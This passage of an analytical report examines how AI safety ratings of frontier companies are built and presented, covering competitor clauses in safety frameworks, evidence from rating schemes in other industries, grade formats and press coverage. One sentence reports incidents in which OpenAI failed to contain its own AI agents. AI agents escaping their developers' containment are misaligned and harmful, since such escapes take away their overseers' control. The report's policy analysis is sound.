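Anthropic's earlier policy set safeguards for each level of capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. But Stelling and colleagues quote an exception already in that policy, under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if its competitors lacked equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

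Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in February 2026 and made competitors central to the rule. The July version (2026) keeps this approach. Its main promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it still has a significant lead |
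| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
| At least one such competitor can't make that argument, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

In the last case, Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing. Separately, it promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, though that effort may not include a delay.

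The second promise sets a relative standard that can raise safety, since Anthropic would have to keep up with careful competitors. But it applies only if there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic could then follow its policy exactly while its own models remained unacceptably dangerous.

Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. If careful companies paused while others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument is reasonable about total risk, because one company's pause might achieve little if its rivals caught up and released equally dangerous models. It is less convincing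 about what Anthropic owes the public for the risk it creates itself.

The new policy also keeps some commitments that do not depend on what others do. For example, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its current protections against its models helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

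#### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025 to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the other company's.

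This clause covers how strong OpenAI's safeguards must be, whereas Anthropic's rules cover when to delay. The conditions would make it hard for OpenAI to lower its requirements quietly, but if "more protective" means more protective than a careless rival, the minimum could still be very low. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

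According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. Version 2.0 had no such provision. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it.

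Each of these judgements may be sensible for a single model, but the added risks can accumulate. Suppose five companies each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each company could call its own addition small, but together they would add one percentage point.

#### What companies did in practice

Companies have sometimes stopped work without a promise from their rivals to do the same. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Anthropic had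 delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks for new advanced models.

OpenAI said it paused to make time for safety and security work. The pause followed several incidents in which the company had failed to contain its own AI agents, which are a more likely cause than its second place in the index. OpenAI also complained that it was making such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and called for shared standards so that careful companies would not fall behind.

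Anthropic's second promise depends on this missing information. A ranking could not supply it, because a company can be safer than all its rivals without having contained the risk. An absolute assessment of each company might supply it if the assessor could see enough of the company's internal work.

### Evidence from other fields

#### Toxic emissions

In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied how companies reacted to environmental ratings from KLD, an agency that advised socially responsible investors. KLD began rating many more companies in the early 2000s, which let the researchers compare the toxic emissions that several hundred companies' plants reported to the US government before and after the expansion.

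Companies that received a poor first rating later improved their emissions more than the other companies. The response was stronger where improvement cost less or where a company stood to gain more from it, as in heavily regulated industries. An AI company might likewise be quicker to publish a whistleblowing policy than to work out how to control a far more capable model.

KLD's ratings mixed absolute and relative standards. For example, KLD marked a company down if it had more than $50 million in hazardous waste liabilities, or if its emissions were among the highest of the companies KLD covered. We therefore can't tell from the study whether managers disliked the poor rating itself or the comparison with other companies.

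The design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but KLD didn't choose at random which companies to rate poorly. A company rated after an unusually dirty year would probably have improved anyway. Chatterji, Durand and colleagues later compared six raters of corporate social responsibility in *Do Ratings of Firms Converge?* (2016) and found little agreement among them, so a company that works to satisfy one rater may not look any better to another.

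#### Restaurant hygiene

In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. These were absolute grades, since every restaurant could get an A.

Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied restaurant hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles County in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Cities within the county made the cards compulsory at different times, so the researchers could compare restaurants with and without them. Inspection scores rose after the cards appeared. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. They also estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

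The hospital data mattered because inspectors might have become more generous once a score of 89 could lose a restaurant customers. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader later challenged the hospital result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Using more complete data, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so illness fell afterwards for another reason. With the same method, they found similar "effects" in other southern counties that had not changed their restaurant grading.

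Inspection scores still rose, but without a fall in illness they are weaker evidence that kitchens became cleaner. Raters of AI companies face a harder version of this problem. A better framework raises a company's score, but there is no equivalent of hospital records to show whether its models have become safer.

#### Hospital stars

The US government's overall star ratings for hospitals, introduced in 2016, are relative grades. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, combined measures such as deaths, infections and readmissions into one score per hospital. It then sorted the scores into five clusters using k-means clustering, which assigns each hospital to the nearest of five central values, moves each value to the average of its cluster, and repeats both steps.

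The boundaries between the stars therefore depend on the scores of all the rated hospitals. If every hospital's score rose by the same amount, the boundaries would rise too and no hospital would gain a star. The ratings also depend on the details of the calculation. After the agency changed its method in December 2017, partly by letting the clustering run until the groups settled, the number of five-star hospitals rose from roughly 80 to more than 330, though patient care had clearly not improved that much in so short a time. In 2021, after years of criticism, the agency simplified the way it combined the measures but kept the clustering.

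It is hard to measure whether the stars improved care because the agency rated hospitals across the country at the same time, leaving few suitable hospitals for comparison. Ryan, Nallamothu and Dimick (2012) used Medicare records from 2000 to 2008 to study earlier public reports on the website that later carried the stars. They found that the reports did not reduce deaths from heart attacks or pneumonia beyond existing trends, but that deaths from heart failure fell slightly.

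Judith Hibbard and colleagues found a clearer response in Wisconsin in 2003. They compared hospitals rated in a public report with hospitals that received their results privately or not at all. The publicly rated hospitals made more efforts to improve, especially where they had scored badly. That report also graded hospitals against each other, so relative grades can motivate at least the weakest performers. But the researchers measured efforts to improve rather than patients' health, and they randomly assigned hospitals only to the private-report and no-report groups.

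Across these fields, the most consistent finding is that organisations react to a bad public result. There is much less evidence that a company near the top works harder to move from second place to first.

### Have AI companies changed after being rated?

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that the index's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and that the higher number of replies "shows that they care". But answering counts in a company's favour, so a company may reply only because it wants a better grade. xAI, which had answered in earlier editions, did not reply this time.

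If AI companies behaved like the polluters in Chatterji and Toffel's study, those with the worst grades should have improved most, but there is little sign that they did. Of the five companies with an overall D or D- in December 2025, only Meta had improved by July 2026, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and DeepSeek had declined. Changes in the panel and the indicators could explain small movements, but probably not xAI's fall of 0.52 or DeepSeek's of 0.55.

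Meta is the most promising case. The institute credited it with more internal and external testing, a more detailed framework and rewards for outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. Meta may have wanted a better grade, but it was also preparing new models and facing new laws. The institute itself linked the fuller frameworks from Meta and four other companies to approaching deadlines in the US and the EU.

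#### One policy, several possible causes

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy within a year of the institute advising it to, which is the clearest example of a company doing what a rater asked. According to Anthropic (2026), the company also posted an updated policy in March 2026 on reporting violations of its safety framework, with more ways for employees to raise concerns.

Another possible explanation is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large AI developers to give employees a protected way to report serious dangers. A company that wrote a policy to comply with the law could also satisfy the institute by publishing it, with little extra work. Both explanations fit the dates and could be partly true.

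In May 2026, OpenAI published a new governance framework, which it said was meant to explain how its practices met Californian and European legal requirements. A rater that looked only at the date could easily count such a document as a response to its own criticism.

Timing can also support the opposite conclusion. SaferAI published low ratings in July 2025, and within about two months xAI and Google DeepMind both released new frameworks with weaker commitments. xAI's February 2025 version had promised to have outsiders test its safeguards. The August version said only that the company "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of the internal councils responsible for oversight with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

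xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks after SaferAI rated them, but the timing doesn't show that the ratings caused the changes. The companies may have written most of the changes before they saw the ratings, and Google DeepMind's new version also covered more kinds of risk. Timing is also not enough to credit the index with Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, which came after the institute's advice.

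#### How a rater could find out

A rater that covers only nine companies could learn more from individual recommendations than from average scores, because comparing averages shows little with so few companies. SaferAI wrote a suggested improvement for each of its 780 combinations of company and criterion. It could publicise a random half of these and send them to the companies, leaving the rest in an appendix. If companies later adopted 20% of the publicised suggestions and 10% of the others, the publicity would be a likely cause of the difference.

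The rater could test the effect of ranking by telling each company only its score on some randomly chosen criteria, and both its score and its rank among its rivals on others. The test would be imperfect because companies could work out some of the comparisons themselves by reading one another's frameworks. But it would still separate wanting a better score from wanting to beat a rival, the two motives in the race-to-the-top argument.

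## Should the result be a letter, a percentage or a maturity level?

How a rater presents its result may partly determine whether managers aim for a standard or only try to beat a rival. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ in July 2026, but it could have reported the same evidence as a percentage or a maturity level. Anthropic's score of 2.66 out of a possible 4.3 is 62%, which many American teachers would mark as a D. Under a maturity model, a company normally moves up only when it has every practice that the next level requires, so Anthropic's D+ in existential safety might have kept it on the first of four levels.

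### Letters

A letter grade is easy to remember, but it covers a range of scores, so readers can't tell whether a company is near the top or the bottom of that range.

#### Rounding up or down

The Future of Life Institute converts its reviewers' letters to numbers, averages them and converts the average back to a letter. It calls the letter values "grade boundaries", which suggests that a company gets a letter only when its average reaches that letter's value. All nine overall grades from July 2026 fit this rule, as do the 48 domain grades that the institute published with their scores in December 2025. Google DeepMind, for example, got a C+ for risk assessment with 2.68, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-.

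The Future of Life Institute's web page for the July edition gives a coarser scale of whole letters, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. The table shows what each company would get under three rules.

| Company | Score | Rounded down (as published) | Rounded to the nearest grade | Whole letters, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
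| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |
| Number of Fs | | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Rounding to the nearest grade would raise the grades of six of the nine companies and leave only Mistral with an F. Anthropic would have had a B- in each of the last three editions, so the institute could not have written that no company scored above a C+.

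Rounding down suits an absolute grade, because a company that nearly meets a requirement still hasn't met it. But it gives a harsh reviewer more influence than a generous one. Suppose six of seven reviewers give a company a C+ (2.3) and the seventh gives it a C (2.0). The average is 2.26, so the company gets a C, even though six reviewers graded it higher. If the seventh reviewer gives a B- (2.7) instead, the average is 2.36 and the company still gets a C+.

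#### OpenAI's change of letter

OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026. That took it below the boundary at 2.3, so its grade fell from a C+ to a C. If four reviewers graded a domain, two of them could have restored the C+ by each raising OpenAI's grade in that domain by one step of 0.3.

The institute marked OpenAI's fall with a downward arrow in its results table. xAI, which lost 0.52, got the same arrow. Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11, almost four times as much as OpenAI, but got no arrow because its score stayed in the D- range.

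The text of the July report still gives OpenAI a C+, and it gives Anthropic a C+ as well. Neither way of rounding produces both grades, since rounding to the nearest grade would give Anthropic a B-. OpenAI's C+ may be left over from the December report, which has a nearly identical sentence.

Letters can also hide progress. OpenAI had a C in July 2025, according to the press report *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns*, so its grades over three editions were C, C+ and C. That looks like a gain that the company then lost. But if the institute also rounded down in 2025, a C could mean anything from 2.0 to just under 2.3, and OpenAI's score could have been up to 0.28 lower in July 2025 than a year later.

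#### Averaging grades that only have an order

Letter grades form an ordinal scale, which means they show order but not whether the gap between a B and a C equals the gap between a C and a D. The psychologist S. S. Stevens argued in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that, strictly speaking, people shouldn't average ordinal data, because an average depends on the size of the gaps. He accepted that people often do it anyway and get useful results.

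Suppose one company gets an A in one domain and an F in another, and a second company gets a C in both. On the institute's scale, where an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0, both companies average 2. A rater who thinks a C is nearly as good as an A might make it worth 3, and the second company would then average 3 against the first company's 2. A rater who thinks a C is barely better than an F might make it worth 1, and the second company would then average 1 against the first company's 2. All three scales rank an A above a C and a C above an F.

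This problem has little effect on the July 2026 ranking. Sorted from best to worst, Anthropic's six domain letters are B+, B, B-, B-, C+ and D+, and OpenAI's are B-, C+, C+, C, C and D+. Anthropic equals or beats OpenAI at every position, so it would have the higher average under any scale that gives better letters higher numbers. The same is true of every other pair of adjacent companies in the ranking except Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

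Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have the same letter in five domains. In the sixth, governance, Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F. The institute still ranks Z.ai higher, by 0.01, though the letters alone would put Alibaba Cloud ahead. Z.ai must have scored higher in at least one of the other five domains, by a margin too small to change the letter.

An F is worth much less than a D-, so several Fs lower a company's average much more than they would if that gap were the same size as the ones just above it. The order of the companies therefore deserves more confidence than their overall letter grades or a claim that exactly three of them failed.

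#### What a C means to different readers

In many American high schools a D is the lowest passing grade, so a C is a modest pass. Americans have also traditionally described a C as average. But Stuart Rojstaczer and Christopher Healy found in *Where A Is Ordinary* (2012) that As made up 43% of all letter grades at American colleges, while Ds and Fs together usually made up less than 10%. A recent graduate may see a C+ as a poor result, while an older reader may see it as slightly above average.

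Other countries use the same letters differently. In England, colleges and employers for decades generally treated a C as the lowest good pass in the exams taken at 16. In the exams taken at 18, even an E is a pass. Until 2009, the European Union's credit system for universities had a letter scale that ranked the students who passed, with an A for the best 10%, a B for the next 25% and a C for the next 30%. A European who remembers that scale could think Anthropic's C+ placed the company near the middle of an acceptable group.

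Readers can take a letter grade as either an absolute or a relative judgment. In the index, a C does not mean adequate performance, and it is above average. The nine companies' mean overall score in July was 1.27, which is a D, and Anthropic scored more than twice that.

A rater can limit the confusion by defining each letter in words, as *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* does. The institute does this for the domain grades on its grading sheets. An overall grade is harder to define, because a company can get a C+ through many combinations of strengths and weaknesses.

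### Percentages

A percentage looks more like an absolute measure than a letter does, because it appears to show how much of the standard a company has met. Anthropic's 34% in the study by Stelling and colleagues is a weighted average of 65 judgements. It doesn't mean that Anthropic carries out 34% of the necessary practices, or that its models are half as dangerous as those of a company with 17%.

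SaferAI's percentages also come from averaging ordered categories, because the researchers choose one of seven unevenly spaced steps for each criterion. A company on the third step for every criterion would score 25% overall. If the steps were evenly spaced, the same ratings would give it 33%. That eight-point difference is almost as large as the gap between G42, at 24%, and OpenAI, at 33%.

#### False precision

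A score given to the nearest percentage point looks accurate to the nearest point. Suppose that reasonable raters typically differ by 15 points on a single criterion, that these differences are independent of one another, and that all 65 criteria have the same weight. Then:

standard error of the overall score = 15 ÷ √65 ≈ 1.9 points

The standard error of the difference between two companies is about 2.6 points. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI would be almost no evidence of a real difference, while its ten-point lead over G42 would be too large to attribute to chance. The 15-point figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a detailed rating can be fairly reliable even when its individual judgements are rough.

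Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the judgements share. If a rater is too strict about everything, all 65 scores will be too low, and so will the total. The same rater is probably too strict with every company, so the comparison between companies is much less affected. SaferAI's percentages may therefore be more reliable for ranking companies than for measuring how far each one is from the standard, even though they look like measures of that distance.

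SaferAI's score for Anthropic fell by one percentage point, from 35% in July 2025 to 34% in the later study, apparently for the same framework. Over the same period, Anthropic's risk governance score rose from 48% to 49%.

#### Why 34% looks like a failed exam

Most readers learned to interpret percentages at school, where 34% is usually a fail, but pass marks vary. They are commonly around 60% in American schools and Chinese universities, and 40% for undergraduates at British universities. India's Central Board of Secondary Education requires only 33%, so Anthropic and OpenAI would both just pass by that standard.

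The peer ceiling of 54% would be a fail in the United States and a comfortable pass in Britain.

A school's pass mark makes sense only for the exams it was set for. Teachers know roughly how well a competent pupil will do, and they can lower the pass mark if they set a harder exam. Nobody has established what a competent AI company would score on SaferAI's scale. Anthropic's 34% may well reflect inadequate risk management, but the evidence for that has to be what is missing from its framework, not the fact that the score is below 50 or 60.

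#### From 2.2 out of 5 to 35%

SaferAI changed its format between its first two ratings. In October 2024 it scored six companies from 0 to 5. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024), published in TIME, called xAI the worst offender and reported that Anthropic led with 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". In July 2025 SaferAI switched to percentages and gave Anthropic 35%, which it labelled "weak".

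| | October 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's score | 2.2 out of 5 | 35% |
| The same score as a percentage | 44% | 35% |
| Anthropic's label | Moderate | Weak |
| xAI's score as a percentage | 0% | 18% |
| Documents that counted | Safety frameworks and other public documents | Safety frameworks only |

A score of 2.2 out of 5 is the same proportion as 44%, so the change of format explains none of the difference between 44% and 35%. The format may still have changed how people reacted. Readers know scores out of five from product reviews, where 2.2 is disappointing, whereas 44% reminds them of an exam.

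The nine-point fall must come from changes in Anthropic's policies, in SaferAI's method or in both. SaferAI had stopped counting research papers and model cards by the second rating, though Semafor described the two ratings as "the same analysis". This change probably lowered the scores of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which publish a lot of safety research. Both scored lower than in 2024.

SaferAI also seems to have widened its criteria. According to TIME, the 2024 researchers looked at how companies tried to find flaws in their models, identify threats and reduce risks. The later study draws on the framework that Campos and colleagues published in February 2025, which adds risk governance. This probably didn't lower Anthropic's score, since governance is its best dimension in the later study. Without governance, Anthropic would have averaged 29% instead of 34%.

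Anthropic's score fell from 44% to 35%, which would have changed its label from "moderate" to "weak" if the boundary had been at, say, 40% in both years. The new label therefore doesn't show that SaferAI had become stricter about what counts as moderate. xAI's score rose from 0 to 18% because the company published a safety framework between the two ratings, which gave SaferAI something to score.

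### Maturity levels

Maturity models describe the stages through which an organisation develops an ability. In strict models, one missing practice keeps an organisation at its current level, however good the rest of its work is.

#### Two strict ladders

Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The US government had wanted a better way to judge companies that bid for software contracts. The model has five levels:

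1. Initial: work is unpredictable and depends on individuals.
2. Managed: each project has a plan, and managers check progress against it.
3. Defined: the whole organisation uses standard processes.
4. Quantitatively managed: managers control processes with statistics.
5. Optimizing: the organisation keeps improving its processes.

In version 1.3, published in 2010, Level 2 covered seven areas of work, including project planning, quality assurance and tracking versions of a product. A company that did six of these well and neglected the seventh stayed at Level 1, which had no requirements. To reach Level 3, a company had to meet the goals for those seven areas and eleven more.

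The Transition Pathway Initiative, which a group of large investors launched in 2017, uses a similar rule to assess how companies manage climate change. Researchers use what a company has published to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a board member or committee is responsible for climate policy. A company generally needs a yes to every question at one level before it can reach the next. The levels originally ran from Level 0, for companies that didn't recognise climate change as a business issue, to Level 4, for those that had built it into their strategy. The initiative later added Level 5, for planning and carrying out the move to a low-carbon business.

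The initiative rates companies' emissions separately, by comparing them with what international climate goals would require. The separate rating matters because a company can have every management practice on the list and still pollute too much. Similarly, an AI company could reach a high maturity level for its procedures while its models remained dangerous.

#### What the rule would do to Anthropic's grades

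Suppose a rater required at least a D- in every domain for Level 1, a C- for Level 2, a B- for Level 3 and an A- for Level 4. These requirements are invented, but the grades are Anthropic's from July 2026.

| Domain | Grade | Level 1 (D-) | Level 2 (C-) | Level 3 (B-) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Current Harms | B- | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | Yes | Yes | Yes |
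| Existential Safety | D+ | Yes | No | No |
| Governance and Accountability | B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information Sharing | B+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic is at Level 1 because of one domain. Its average of 2.66 would put it at Level 2, almost at Level 3.

The two methods also reward different kinds of work. If Anthropic raised its information sharing grade to an A+, its average would rise by at least 0.1 and its overall grade would become a B-, but it would stay at Level 1. If it raised its existential safety grade from a D+ to a C-, its average would rise by less than 0.07, but it would move up to Level 2. A manager would therefore publish more documents to improve the letter grade, but work on controlling advanced AI to improve the level.

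The rule also avoids the problem of averaging ordered categories. To find a company's lowest grade, a rater only has to know that a D+ is worse than a C-, and doesn't have to decide how much worse.

This approach suits safety when one weakness can defeat the other protections. If thieves can easily copy a model, the company's filters for harmful requests won't stop them from misusing it. The approach suits some other subjects less well. Secrecy about lobbying is a fault, but it doesn't make a company's tests of whether its models could help someone build biological weapons any less useful.

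#### What levels hide

On the invented ladder, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be at Level 1 and the other six companies at Level 0. Meta and Mistral would have the same result, although Meta got one F in July and Mistral got five. Each of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition would have had the same level then as in July, so readers would have missed both Meta's improvement and xAI's decline.

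Maturity levels leave many companies tied, which gives readers little to rank and encourages them to judge each company against the standard. A company gains less from being slightly ahead of a rival at the same level. It may also have little reason to improve if it lacks several of the practices required for the next level and can't complete them all soon.

CMMI partly solves this by letting an organisation choose a separate level for each area of work instead of one level overall. A table of six domain levels would show that Meta has one serious gap and that Mistral has gaps almost everywhere.

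The results also depend heavily on which practices the rater requires for the lowest level. The July evidence sheets record no independent review of safety evaluations at any of the nine companies. If Level 1 required such a review, all nine would be at Level 0, but if the requirement began at Level 3, some could reach Level 2 without one.

#### Maturity models for AI

Most maturity models for responsible AI assume that companies develop in a particular order. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) criticises this assumption. In Microsoft's model, for example, the support of senior managers comes last. That may be realistic for a large corporation, but in a small company the founder is often the first person to take the subject seriously. One start-up told the researchers it was worried that it would score poorly on a maturity model because it had no written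 policies, even though it was already doing the work.

Their own model therefore prescribes no order. It turns the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) into 60 statements about what a company does, such as regularly checking its systems for bias. It groups the statements into nine topics, and an evaluator can score either the statements or just the topics.

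Evaluators judge each item as low, medium or high in three respects:

- coverage, or how many of the relevant activities the company carries out;
- robustness, which includes whether the work is regular, well funded and done by trained people;
- input diversity, or how many kinds of people inside and outside the company contribute.

A low counts as one point, a medium as two and a high as three. The total determines a score from 1 to 5.

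| Total points | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 |

A company with high coverage, high robustness and low input diversity gets seven points and a score of 3. A company with one high, one medium and one low rating gets the same score with six points. Evaluators then average the scores for related statements. Strong work can therefore make up for weak work, as it can in SaferAI's percentages, and a missing practice doesn't cap a company's result as it would in CMMI.

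Dotan and colleagues expect evaluators to differ widely in how they apply the guidelines, and had tried the maturity model only with a small group of investors, start-up leaders and experts. They also warn that companies could use it to look responsible without reducing harm, because it measures what a company does rather than how well those efforts work. NIST's framework covers AI systems in general, so a frontier AI developer could do well on it without showing that it can contain an AI model capable of catastrophic harm.

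Their objection to a fixed order is a good reason not to copy a maturity ladder designed for large software suppliers, but it is a weaker argument against setting a minimum. A frontier developer may write its policy before or after it starts testing, but either way it needs to test for dangerous capabilities before it releases a model.

Frontier developers already have a scale of levels for security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, defines five levels by the attackers a company could probably stop. A company can keep out amateurs at the first level, criminal syndicates and insiders at the third, and the most capable states' highest-priority operations at the fifth. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited Google DeepMind with basing its security requirements on these levels.

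RAND's levels are easier to interpret than a C or 34%, because each one corresponds to a result that people care about. A government worried about foreign spies can see that the third level isn't enough. Raters can't yet define similar levels for existential safety, because nobody knows which practices would be enough to control a far more capable system.

### Using more than one format

A rater doesn't have to choose a single format, because the weaknesses of one can be covered by another. For Anthropic in July 2026, the institute could have published a result like this, using the invented ladder above:

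| Part of the result | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Level | 1 of 4 |
| What prevents Level 2 | Existential Safety (D+, needs C-) |
| Average score | 2.66 out of 4.3 |
| Change since December | Down 0.01 |

The level is the best headline for a reader who wants to know whether a company meets a minimum standard, if the rater states which level it considers adequate. The company can see from the second row what to work on. The average shows movement within a level and would have revealed xAI's decline.

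## How do journalists, companies and lawmakers read the grades?

The full July 2026 report from the Future of Life Institute runs to more than 120 pages, so most people who know its grades probably learned them from a journalist. The journalist has to decide whether to begin with the companies' ranking or with the finding that none of them is good enough.

The table below compares eleven news stories and newsletters on three sets of grades. They include *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (*Here & Now*, Iowa Public Radio, 2026), Kachwala's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Reuters, 2025), Davies' *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* (Euronews, 2025), *'Most harmful' AI revealed in new safety study* (The Independent), *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (Tech Brew, 2025) and Krishan's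 *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (newsletter, 2026). The eleven show that writers framed the same grades differently, but they are not a measured sample, so they can't show how common each framing is.

| Story | Grades | Headline leads with | Opening leads with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Weakened pledges | Weakened pledges |
| NDTV (AFP) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Adequacy | Rank, then adequacy |
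| eWeek | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Adequacy | Adequacy, then rank |
| Iowa Public Radio (*Here & Now*) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Weakened pledges | Weakened pledges |
| Krishan | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Rank | Rank |
| Kachwala (Reuters) | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Adequacy | Adequacy |
| Davies (Euronews) | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Adequacy | Adequacy |
| The Independent | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Rank | Adequacy |
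| Tech Brew | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Adequacy | Adequacy |
| Kulp (Fortune) | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Three named companies | Adequacy |
| Semafor | SaferAI, July 2025 | Adequacy | Adequacy |

### Three openings for the July 2026 grades

Axios's headline and first sentence were about companies weakening their commitments, which compares the companies with their own past rather than with each other or with a standard of adequate safety. Anthropic's first place came later, in the same sentence as its C+. Axios also warned readers that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The warning matters more for the level of the grades than for their order, because worried reviewers are likely to grade every company strictly.

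The first sentence of the AFP story that NDTV carried included both messages, that Anthropic scored highest but that the industry is failing to deal with "existential" threats. The second paragraph covered only which companies had moved up or down. NDTV wrote its own headline, which was about AI companies around the world lagging on safety. Boursorama's headline for a French AFP story on the same index was about Mistral coming last. French and Indian readers could therefore have formed quite different ideas of what the institute had found.

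eWeek used the leader's grade to describe the whole industry, with a headline saying that no major lab had done better than a C+. It told its readers, many of whom buy technology for businesses, that this "exposes a governance gap, not a simple ranking of safe and unsafe vendors". Semafor had used the same approach for SaferAI's ratings a year earlier, when it wrote that even companies known for promoting safety, such as Anthropic, were nowhere near having strong risk management.

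If the best company is inadequate, the others must be too. Readers therefore learn something about all nine companies when a journalist reports the leader's name, its grade and the rater's view of that grade, but only about the leader when a headline just names it.

### Headlines that go further than the grades

The Independent promised in its headline to reveal the "most harmful" AI, but the article never identified one. Readers might have assumed it was Alibaba Cloud, which the article placed last overall. But in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba Cloud a D+ for Current Harms, and the only F in that domain went to xAI, which ranked fourth of eight overall. That F doesn't show that xAI's models did the most harm, because the domain then consisted of benchmark results, privacy, watermarking and protection against fine-tuning.

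Tech Brew first published Kulp's article with a headline about AI labs' poor marks that named no company. Fortune republished it under the headline that singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, although Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had also received an F for existential safety. Fortune's wording, "labs like" those three, was accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the problem lay with three companies rather than with most of the industry.

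Stories about adequacy can mislead too. Kachwala's headline said that companies "fail to meet global standards", which suggests that such standards have already been agreed. The Future of Life Institute had called the standards "emerging", given the EU's code of practice as an example, and said that many companies partly met them. Kachwala kept the word "emerging" in the story's first sentence but gave no grades or ranks, so readers could not tell that the results ranged from C+ to D-.

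Krishan opened by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". The experts had graded nine companies, so they could at most have said that Anthropic was the best of those nine. "Safest" is also a relative word, so a company can be the safest of the nine and still be inadequate. A reader who saw only the first sentence might miss this, but Krishan evidently understood it, since the title puts "safest" in quotation marks and the article asks what Anthropic's problems imply about the other companies.

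The Independent gave its readers an actual standard, which most of the other stories lacked. It quoted the reviewer Stuart Russell asking companies to prove that they could cut the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. Russell said that companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three. He gave no period for those figures, so they aren't directly comparable with his yearly limit, but readers can still see an enormous gap that they could not have learned about from a rank or a D.

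### The rater's own headlines

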